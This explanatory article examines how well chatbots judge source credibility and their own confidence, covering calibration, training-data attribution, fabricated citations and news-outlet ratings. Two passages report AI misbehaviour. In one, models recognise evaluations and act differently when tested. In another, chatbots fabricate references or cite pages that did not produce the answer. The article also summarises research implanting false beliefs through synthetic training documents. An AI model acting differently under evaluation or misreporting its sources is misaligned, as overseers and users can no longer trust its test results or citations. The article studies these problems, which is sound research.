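# Whether chatbots can judge the credibility of their sources and their own reliability

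## The questions a chatbot is asked about its sources and itself

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and an interface for talking to it. People use chatbots to look up facts, and they can then ask where an answer came from, whether that source is any good, and how certain the chatbot is. Computer scientists and psychologists now study how accurately chatbots answer these follow-up questions. They borrow much of their vocabulary from weather forecasting and from research on metacognition, a person's monitoring of their own knowledge.

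Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the United States approved Leqembi, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and the chatbot answers 6 July 2023. The user asks where the date came from, and the chatbot names a press release from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The user then asks whether that is a good source, and the chatbot says yes, because the FDA is the agency that approves drugs in the United States. Finally, the user asks how sure the chatbot is, and it says about 95%.

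The four answers have little to do with each other, though the chatbot gives them all in the same even tone. It either reproduces the date from its training or copies it from a web page it has just fetched. The press release may be a page it opened, or it may be a guess, because an FDA press release is a plausible source for any US approval date. The favorable assessment of the FDA depends on what the training text contained about the agency in general, and would be the same if the date were wrong. The chatbot generates the 95% figure as it does any other text, and the figure may or may not match how often such answers are right.

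A chatbot can give the right date but invent the press release it cites, cite a real press release but misread it, or do everything correctly but report only 60% confidence. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates and fabricated citations among ChatGPT's known faults, and warns that it can sound confident when it is wrong.

Even the approval date is ambiguous, because the FDA approved Leqembi twice. The FDA (2023) announced accelerated approval on 6 January 2023. This route allows drugs for serious conditions to be approved based on an indirect measure, in this case a reduction of amyloid plaques in the brain. After a trial with 1,795 patients confirmed a clinical benefit, the FDA converted the approval to a traditional one. *FDA grants traditional approval for Leqembi for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, the drug makers' summary, dates the conversion to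 6 July 2023. A user in Europe might instead want the date of the EU authorisation, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives as 15 April 2025.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. These probabilities are the closest thing a model has to a built-in measure of certainty, but they are probabilities of words rather than of claims being true. If a model splits its probability between "January" and "July" after the words "The FDA approved Leqembi in", it may be because there were two approvals, one in each month, so the split doesn't have to mean the model is unsure.

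A set of numbers called the model's weights determines these probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has roughly 600 billion weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use a conversation does not change them.

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, the model processes an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Nobody marks the statements in those documents as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent text and has to approximate the whole distribution. Developers call the result a base model.

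This works very well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling, and for facts that recur often, such as the capitals of countries. It works badly for one-off details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a rough lower limit on errors about facts that follow no pattern. A base model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text should get at least as large a share of those facts wrong as the share that appears exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors. The theorem describes an idealised setting, but the behaviour is easy to find in practice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for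 Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in autumn.

News outlets widely reported the US approval of Leqembi, so a model has a fair chance of recalling the date. The approval date of an obscure drug in a small country is closer to the birthday case, and a chatbot may well state both dates in the same format and equally fluently.

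Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers and reward the kinds of response they want. Much of the chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including its tendency to write "I don't know" or to put "I'm fairly confident" before a claim. A base model also produces such phrases, since people write them, but post-training shapes when the assistant uses them about its own answers.

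### Two senses of "source"

When a user asks a chatbot for its source, "source" can mean a document that the model processed in training. Such documents changed the model's weights, but the model keeps no copy of them to consult when it answers. It ordinarily also has no record of which document a piece of knowledge came from (its provenance). If it names a document anyway, it is reconstructing a likely origin.

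A source can also be a web page. A search-enabled assistant fetches pages while it answers, and the software adds their text to the model's input along with the user's question. The model can then quote the page and link to it, so the user can check its answer to "where did you get that?"

Researchers call the knowledge stored in a model's weights parametric and the knowledge in the text it is given contextual. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Training documents can contradict each other, which makes the model's recall unstable, and a fetched page can contradict what the model recalls. Leqembi could produce both, with January and July dates scattered through the training data and a newer page reporting a status that the model cannot recall. The paper also reports that contradicting text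 was least likely to change a model's answer when the fact was changeable or disputed. This is a problem for facts that change over time, because a user would want the model to follow the newer page.

A wrong page can also override what a chatbot already knows. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tests this ("RAG", retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from fetched documents). The test used questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had answered correctly with no document. Depending on the test set, the model got 86 to 94% of them right when given a correct document and 20 to 32% when given a wrong one. These figures come from one small model and may overstate or understate how well larger ones do, but they show that search can make a model's answers worse.

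An answer can mix the two kinds of source without showing which parts came from which. The FDA's release about the traditional approval gives the date of the earlier one only as "in January". A chatbot that cites this release for "6 January 2023" must have taken the day from somewhere else, perhaps from its weights. The citation looks fine, but the page does not fully support the sentence. Groundedness is the extent to which cited pages support the statements that cite them, and answers lack it often enough to matter. Popular Science's *Why you shouldn't trust everything you find in an AI web search* describes research from May 2026 in which the citations did not support 11% of the results in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results.

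### Credibility and truth

Source credibility is how much a source deserves to be believed, given its record, methods and expertise. It is a property of the source as a whole, separate from whether any one claim is true. For example, US military intelligence grades a source with a letter, from A (a history of complete reliability) to E, and grades the information separately with a number, from 1 (confirmed) to 5. A confirmed fact from a moderately reliable source is graded C1.

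A decent source can yield a wrong date, as the Leqembi case shows. *New Alzheimer's Drug Leqembi is Granted Full FDA Approval* (2023), an article on a news site for psychiatrists, has the date 6 January 2023 directly below its headline. The staff wrote the article in January about the accelerated approval, then updated it in July with a new headline but kept the old date, giving the date of the update only in a note further down. Software that pairs the headline with the nearest date will put full approval six months too early, and a chatbot that then defends the answer by citing the site's quality has not shown that the date is right. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* advises users to check when a cited page was published or updated.

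A weak source can also be correct. An anonymous forum post, for example, can have the right date. Popular Science makes this point about a March 2026 test in which, 71.4% of the time, GPT-5 quoted sources that a fact-checking database rated as reliable. The other answers had weaker sources, but nobody had shown them to be wrong.

A model's preference for a source is also distinct from the source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information under different source labels, and 11 of them favoured both kinds of institutional source over both kinds of individual. This source preference is a measurable effect of the name alone. It may match credibility, and probably does for a drug date, but a model can have it without having assessed the source's methods.

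### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

The user's last question was how sure the chatbot is. The chatbot replies by stating its confidence, and people could want several things from that statement.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues explains calibration with the statistician Philip Dawid's analogy of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the usual terms for poor calibration, which are overconfidence when confidence exceeds accuracy and underconfidence when it falls short.

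A model can be wrong most of the time and still be well calibrated:

A model that answers 100 questions with 30% confidence in each answer and gets 30 right is perfectly calibrated, even though 70 of its answers are wrong.

Another chatbot that gets 60 answers right while stating 95% confidence in each answer is twice as accurate but badly calibrated. Which chatbot is more useful depends on whether the user can check the answers another way.

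Even leading models can have low accuracy on factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. The remaining questions include those a model declined to answer as well as those it got wrong. A model that knows more is not necessarily better calibrated. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply answer "I don't know" to questions in the language, while a model that knows a little has to work out which of its answers to rely on.

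Calibration is measured over many answers, so the 95% confidence in the Leqembi date cannot be well or badly calibrated on its own. One wrong answer at 95% does not show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model gets about one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong.

A user who has asked for a single date wants the chatbot's stated confidence to be lower when the answer is wrong. This property is discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) illustrates how it differs from calibration. Model A reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 10% of answers that are wrong. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, eight points too high,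 but a user who double-checked every answer below 90% would catch all its errors.

According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, while a total lack of discrimination means the score carries no information. Poor discrimination is also harder to fix. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that developers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but improving discrimination typically requires changes to the model's design or training.

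*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the confidence a model states in words or figures and the confidence researchers derive from its token probabilities measure different things, and that models are mostly overconfident when they have to state their confidence. The question "How sure are you?" can therefore have two different answers for the same model and the same date.

### Trustworthiness in general

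A user might finish by asking whether the chatbot is trustworthy at all. Good calibration on factual questions would help with the Leqembi date, but it would not be enough to answer this question.

One reason is that a model may not need to know much about itself to give sensible confidence figures. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. A model could therefore look self-aware on a trivia test just by recognising hard questions. That skill doesn't help when the user asks whether the chatbot opened the FDA release before citing it, or how it arrived at the date. To answer, the chatbot has to report what it did, and a chatbot that is right about 80% of the time when it gives a drug date with 80% confidence could still claim to have checked a page it never fetched.

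Chatbots may also behave differently when they are being tested. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that hallucinations have become less common, and that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. For such a model, a good score on a test of factual confidence is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

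## Why a model cannot trace where it learned something

When a user asks a chatbot without web search where it learned Leqembi's approval date, the chatbot can draw only on its weights. Because of how pretraining calculates those weights, they can store the date without any record of the page it came from.

### One training step

In each step of pretraining, the model predicts every token $x_i$ of a document $x$ from the tokens before it. The loss measures how badly these predictions turned out:

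$$L(x;\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. A token that the model gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave 1% adds about 4.6.

The training algorithm then works out the gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$. The gradient contains one number per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

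$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(x_t;\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ keeps each shift small. In practice developers process many documents per step and rescale the gradients, but this doesn't affect the argument. After $T$ steps the weights are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla L(x_t;\theta_t)$$

The final weights are the starting weights plus a very long sum of shifts, and the individual shifts can't be worked out from the total alone. Someone who sees only the number 12 can't tell whether it came from 5 + 7 or from 4 + 8. A developer could in principle save every shift in a log, but each entry would contain one number for every weight in the model, and the model would have no access to the log when it answers.

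An imaginary model with a single weight, $w$, shows what happens when two training documents disagree. The model only has to complete the sentence "Leqembi received full approval on 6 ..." with either "July" or "January". It gives "July" a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, so at $w = 0$ each month has a probability of 50%. With a learning rate of 0.4, training on a page with the July date raises $w$ by $0.4\,(1-p)$, and training on a page with the January date lowers it by $0.4\,p$.

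The model first processes the drug makers' summary, which gives the correct July date. The weight rises to 0.20 and the probability of "July" rises to 55%. The model then processes the psychiatry news page, which gives a January date under a headline about full approval. The weight falls to −0.02 and the probability of "July" falls to 49.5%.

Nobody can tell from a weight of −0.02 that the model processed two pages, or which of them had the July date. A model that had processed neither page would have a weight of 0 and give almost the same answers. If the January page came first, the weight would end at +0.02 instead, because each shift depends on the weight before it.

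The rule also doesn't depend on who published a page. If July pages outnumber January pages two to one, the probability of "July" settles around 67%, whether those pages come from the FDA or an anonymous forum. Large models are more complicated, but frequency matters for them too. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training data partly by how often each claim occurs.

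The weights do retain some information about when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on six sets of questions and answers, one set after another. The questions were about 16,000 famous people, with their names replaced by random strings so that the model could not draw on what it already knew. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, even for people who were not in the probe's training examples.

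The trace is fairly persistent. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers trained the model to name the stage, it was right about 80% of the time. But each stage covered thousands of people, so knowing that the model learned a date late in training does little to help a user check it.

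### When the source is part of the text

Pretraining loses a document's source only if the text doesn't include it. If a page begins with its web address or contains the words "the FDA announced", the model is trained to predict those tokens too, and it can learn to associate them with what follows.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model can learn to cite the documents it was trained on. They generated 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave every document an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents. Then they trained it to answer questions and cite the identifier of the supporting document, using examples from half of the documents,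 and tested it on the other half.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could answer questions about the test documents but could hardly cite them. It ranked the right document first for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly when the identifier appeared after every sentence. The researchers think the model links a single identifier to the document as a whole, while a question concerns one fact in it.

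Repeating each document's identifier added about 80% to the number of training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another version took less computation and worked reasonably well. It kept one identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The model also needed to process each document several times with its sentences in different orders. Copying single facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

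The model cited the wrong document more often than the right one, even though the conditions were favourable. The software only allowed it to output identifiers that existed, so it could not invent a source. Each fact also appeared in exactly one document, whereas the Leqembi date appears on a great many pages, and a model's knowledge of it may have no single source. TinyLlama is a very small model and Khalifa and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, so a large model might do much better with the same training. Their experiment does show that the obstacle is partly a result of how developers choose to train models. Standard pretraining does not teach a model to cite, and a developer willing to pay for that training could change this.

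A source label can also change how much a model learns from a document. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) again replaced the names of famous people with random strings, and added "definitions" that linked each string to a person. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with tag A always agreed with the questions and answers about the person, and those with tag B never did. The second stage included new definitions with both tags, but no questions that would show which were right.

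The researchers then asked about the new people and found that the model had absorbed more of the definitions with tag A, although only the tag distinguished them. Nobody had programmed it to weigh sources. Ordinary training had adjusted its weights so that tag A definitions had more effect on later answers. In a variant where the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with tag A better than true ones with tag B.

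The effect was small and the data were artificial. The researchers also could not explain one result: when they asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with tag A.

The researchers also looked for the tag inside the model afterwards. When the tag, string and name appeared in the usual order, a probe could not recover from the model's activations which tag had come with a person's definition. It could when the string came before the tag. A source can therefore affect what a model learns without leaving a trace that a simple probe can find. A chatbot might be accurate about drug approvals because it learned from the FDA's pages and still be unable to identify any of them.

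*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, describes a related effect with low-quality data. They trained models on text that was seven-eighths junk and measured how much useful knowledge the models stored relative to their size. Junk that resembled random facts reduced this capacity considerably, even though the models processed every useful item as often as before. The reduction was smaller when Allen-Zhu and Li marked the useful documents with a special token, similar to a domain name such as wikipedia.org. With the token, models that processed each useful item 300 times stored as much as models trained without junk did after 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them, and suggest adding domain names to all pretraining data.

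In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put the source's web address in front of each document for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Adding a suitable address to the prompt later also improved the model's performance and reduced harmful output, so the model had evidently learned what kind of text goes with what kind of site. That is much less than knowing where each fact came from. A model can learn what a government press release looks like without being able to say which release gave the date of a particular approval.

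### Training on text labelled as false

A model may be able to learn from source labels, but Slocum and colleagues found that a clear warning at the top of a document mostly doesn't stop it from absorbing the contents.

They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a medium-sized open model. For each fact, they had another model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all describing a world in which the fact was true. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the actual 350°F. After training on these documents, the model applied most of the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them in arguments with a second model.

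The researchers then repeated the training with a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in the most absurd claims, for instance that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones.

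When the researchers showed the model a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the document as false. During training, it either didn't use this ability or used it and absorbed the claims anyway. The update rule helps explain why, since the disclaimer's tokens contribute to the loss like any others, and so do the hundreds of tokens after it, which still push the weights towards predicting 450°F.

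One kind of label did work when Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction in each one to pretend that the false facts were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the facts. They suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role without affecting its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of documents.

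How credible the documents looked also didn't matter. The researchers rewrote them to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and the model believed the claims about equally. Whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more.

This result probably doesn't contradict the experiment with tags A and B. In that experiment, the model had gone through a stage of training in which the tag predicted which definitions proved correct. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, a famous name predicted nothing because all the documents agreed. Real pretraining data must fall between these two cases, and neither experiment measured how much a model discounts an unreliable site it has encountered thousands of times. Slocum and colleagues also used an extreme amount of false text. Implanted beliefs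 typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single claim, so one misdated news page poses little danger to a fact that many other pages state correctly.

When Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked what it was, the model usually failed to name the implanted fact in a single answer. Some versions of the model did mention it, but they did so about as often when asked for something *true* from their recent training. The topic came up readily in either case, and the model showed no sign of having marked the claim as doubtful.

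Correcting the falsehood may not undo all of its effects either. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false facts and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. They asked the models about each fact directly and had them play a card game in which their factual answers led to a scored choice. After the false training, the models chose the false answer to direct questions 95.8 to 100% of the time, while false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Further training on the truth restored the correct answers but not the decisions based on them. A developer who checks a corrected model only by asking it for the fact would therefore miss the part of the problem that remains.

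### Tracing an answer from the outside

Researchers who have both a model and its training data can try to trace where the model learned something, which the model itself can't do. *NanoKnow* (2026), which provides a benchmark for studying models whose training data is known, calls this an open research question.

The most direct way would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for every document in a pretraining collection. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a document $x$ on an answer is

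$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x;\theta)$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the log of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last factor is the gradient from the training step, which gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights. The Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place, and $\nabla f$ translates the change in the weights into a change in the answer. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

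In the one-weight model, the formula gives the July page a score of about +1 for the answer "July" and the January page about −1. It can calculate each page's effect because it takes the pages as input, whereas the model has only its weight of −0.02, which contains no record of them.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so even for TinyLlama it would have more than a billion billion entries. Researchers have to approximate it, and they also need a gradient for every document they want to consider. Khalifa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Roger Grosse and colleagues that scaled the technique up to large language models. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is only roughly true of language models.

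A high score also doesn't guarantee that a document is a good citation, because a document can make an answer more probable without stating the fact. For example, a page that lists many other drugs approved on 6 July could make "6 July" more likely after "approved on" without mentioning Leqembi. The page would have contributed to the model's answer, but a reader couldn't use it to verify that answer.

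Searching the training data for passages that match the answer word for word takes less computation, and it produces text that a person can read and judge. But a match only shows that the words were in the training data, and the string "6 July 2023" occurs on many pages about other things. The search also misses pages that give the same fact in different words. *NanoKnow* describes a statistical variant, which counts the documents that contain both the subject of a question and its answer, and compares that count with how often the model answers correctly. This can show that a model answers questions about well-documented facts more accurately, but not which document it learned a given fact from.

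All these methods need the training data. *NanoKnow* notes that much of the research on how models combine stored knowledge with supplied text has used models whose pretraining data is unknown. Outsiders cannot even check whether a particular page was in that data.

### References composed from memory

An ordinary user has none of these tools and can only ask the chatbot. Without search, the chatbot composes a reference from likely parts. For Leqembi, that might be an FDA press release with a title beginning "FDA approves" and a date in early July. The press release may be real, particularly if many pages cite it, but the reference would look the same if no such document existed.

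Scientific references are especially prone to error. Journal names and the surnames of well-known researchers in a field follow patterns. Page numbers and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of articles) follow hardly any, and most of them appear rarely in the training data, much like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues asked about. A reference that a model produces from memory will therefore probably look right overall but have errors in the details that a reader needs to find the article.

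Researchers therefore check separately whether a cited article exists and whether its details are correct. For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers, then looked up all 115 references in databases such as Medline and Google Scholar. Fabricated references and incorrect details were both common.

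A larger audit appeared in the journal BMJ Open in April 2026. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and also asked for scientific references. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), a summary of the audit, gives a median completeness score of 40% for the references. None of the chatbots produced a fully accurate reference list, because of fabricated citations and other errors. They still answered with consistent confidence and refused only two of the 250 questions.

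The audit's researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025, so the figures describe models that are now well over a year and a half old. They also designed the questions to draw the chatbots towards misinformation. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) gives the audit's main result in its title, and that share would presumably be lower for everyday questions. It's less clear that the wording would affect the references. A reference to a real article can lack a DOI or half its authors, so a completeness score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the references were invented.

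One possible reason for the poor references, according to BMJ Group, is that chatbots can typically draw only on open-access or publicly available articles, which make up 30 to 50% of published studies. For many of the other studies, a model may have processed only an abstract or an entry in another work's bibliography.

Newer models still invent references, though they differ in how often they give any. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* asked three chatbots about rosacea, a skin disease. The share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2 to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0 to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Omitting references is less satisfying for the user but often more honest, because a model working from memory has no record of its sources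 to consult. It also improves a chatbot's score in a study that counts only fabricated references, but would lower it in one that scores completeness.

A chatbot with search can cite real pages, but a link to a real page doesn't guarantee that the answer came from it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced facts in the fetched passages with false ones and asked the models again to see whether the answers changed to match. Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims that could have carried a citation came from memory. In these cases the model cites a passage that agrees with what it has already written, so a reader who checks the link finds the claim confirmed and can't tell that the answer didn't come from the page.

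## How models weigh the credibility of sources they are shown

A web search for Leqembi's approval date could return both the FDA's press release, which gives the July date, and the psychiatry news page, which gives the misleading January date. A chatbot that fetches both has to give the FDA's page more weight to answer correctly. Researchers test this ability either by asking a model how reliable a source is or by showing it two sources that contradict each other and recording which one it follows. The same model can give different results on the two tests.

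### Ratings of news outlets

Most tests of models' credibility ratings use news outlets, because human experts have already rated thousands of them. Journalists at the rating service NewsGuard score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site corrects its errors, discloses its owners and avoids deceptive headlines. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, sites that score 60 or more count as reliable.

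Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared six models' verdicts with NewsGuard's on 2,286 English-language outlets, a little under half of which NewsGuard rated unreliable. They gave each model the text of each outlet's homepage and asked whether the outlet was reliable, without defining the word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets. Some did much worse on the reliable ones, with GPT-4o mini calling 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

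The two results have to be read together, because a model that called every outlet unreliable would catch all the bad ones. Some of the errors may also come from the test. A homepage doesn't show everything NewsGuard checks, such as how an outlet handles corrections, and borderline outlets don't fit a yes-or-no answer well. A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), rates some outlets as medium credibility, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of them unreliable. The models were often over 90% accurate on outlets at the two ends of MBFC's scale.

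In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models even less information, only the web address of each news site. The current version of the study covers nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models rated 7,523 sites from 0 to 1 and could answer −1 if they didn't know a site. Every model gave reuters.com more than 0.9.

All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. Yang and Menczer compared these ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two raters rank the sites in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.79 between two models, but only 0.50 between a model and human experts. The models therefore often differed from the experts in the same ways, so getting the same verdict on a site from three chatbots is weaker evidence than getting it from three independent raters.

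Within each company's range, larger models declined to rate sites more often than smaller ones, which made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. Models had less information about unpopular sites, which are the ones users are most likely to need help with.

### Political skew

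Loru and colleagues found that, among outlets NewsGuard considers reliable, models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. They checked this on equal-sized samples, so the result doesn't depend on how many outlets of each kind were in the data.

Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's, then compared the differences for sites shared mostly by Democrats with those for sites shared mostly by Republicans. Seven of the nine models significantly favoured the left-leaning sites, while GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant skew. When told to identify as a Republican, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites. Of the three political roles tested, "an Independent" produced the ratings closest to the experts'.

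Loru and colleagues suspect the skew arises because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so a model marks down legitimate right-leaning journalism when it uses some of the same words. They don't think the skew means that models have a political allegiance. The keywords that models gave to explain why an outlet was unreliable often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state".

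*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) offers another explanation. It compared three open models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with MBFC's expert ratings and with opinion surveys. The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with the experts' (0.80 to 0.93) than with the public's. In the United States, Democrats' trust in the outlets also tracked the experts' ratings fairly well, while Republicans' did not, so a model that simply followed the experts would seem to lean left.

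This may be why the models' ratings resembled those of Democrats, but it can't explain the skew in the two larger studies. Both measured how far models' ratings departed from expert ratings, so a model that copied the experts perfectly would have shown no skew. The experts may also be skewed, but neither study could detect this because both used expert ratings as the standard.

### Judgement or reputation

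Researchers disagree about how models reach the same judgments as experts. Loru and colleagues argue that experts apply explicit standards when they judge an outlet, whereas models reproduce word associations. They coined the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces checking.

Their best evidence comes from removing the homepage. When the models saw only a web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The scores should have fallen much further if the models had based their verdicts mainly on the homepage's content.

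Yang and Menczer similarly hypothesise that models summarise how the training data describes an outlet, which would also explain why models from different companies agree so well. If so, someone could improve a site's rating by filling the web with fake reviews of it.

A model might also have memorised the experts' ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of the rating services used in the study. GPT-OSS 120B named one in 1.8% of its explanations and Llama 3.3 70B in 0.04%, while Mixtral 8x7B never did. These shares are small, but a model can reproduce a rating without naming the service. To the extent that models repeat memorised ratings, comparing their ratings with MBFC's measures how well they remember MBFC's.

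People rely on reputation too, however, and few of those who trust Reuters have looked up its corrections policy. The homepage also improved Gemini's verdicts somewhat, and the crudest version of the association theory seems to be wrong. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) counted how often outlets' names appear with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of pretraining text. The counts didn't match the models' preferences. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. But the counts don't distinguish praise from criticism, so models could still have learned these reputations from the content of the documents.

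Loru and colleagues also had 50 untrained volunteers and a group of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents assess Italian news sites by the same procedure. Each chose five criteria from a list of six, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both groups could assess, the volunteers' verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents were better at spotting unreliable sites and caught all of them, but they also rejected many reliable ones. They ranked disclosure of a site's owners high among the criteria, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers tended to rank it last. This ranking doesn't prove that the agents applied the criterion when they judged the sites.

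Both accounts predict that models will agree closely with experts about well-known outlets, so such agreement can't settle the dispute. The accounts make different predictions when an outlet is new, or when its quality has changed since the model's training. A model that can only recall reputations would have none to recall for a site launched last month, and its rating of a newspaper that has since fired its reporters would be out of date.

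### Which source a model follows

Earlier research on conflicting documents largely ignored who wrote them. *Whose Facts Win?* cites work from 2022 in which models preferred the more relevant passage. It describes a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues as examining how relevance and style, but not the source, affect which evidence models find convincing. Later experiments kept the content the same and changed only the source, and showed that the source has an effect of its own.

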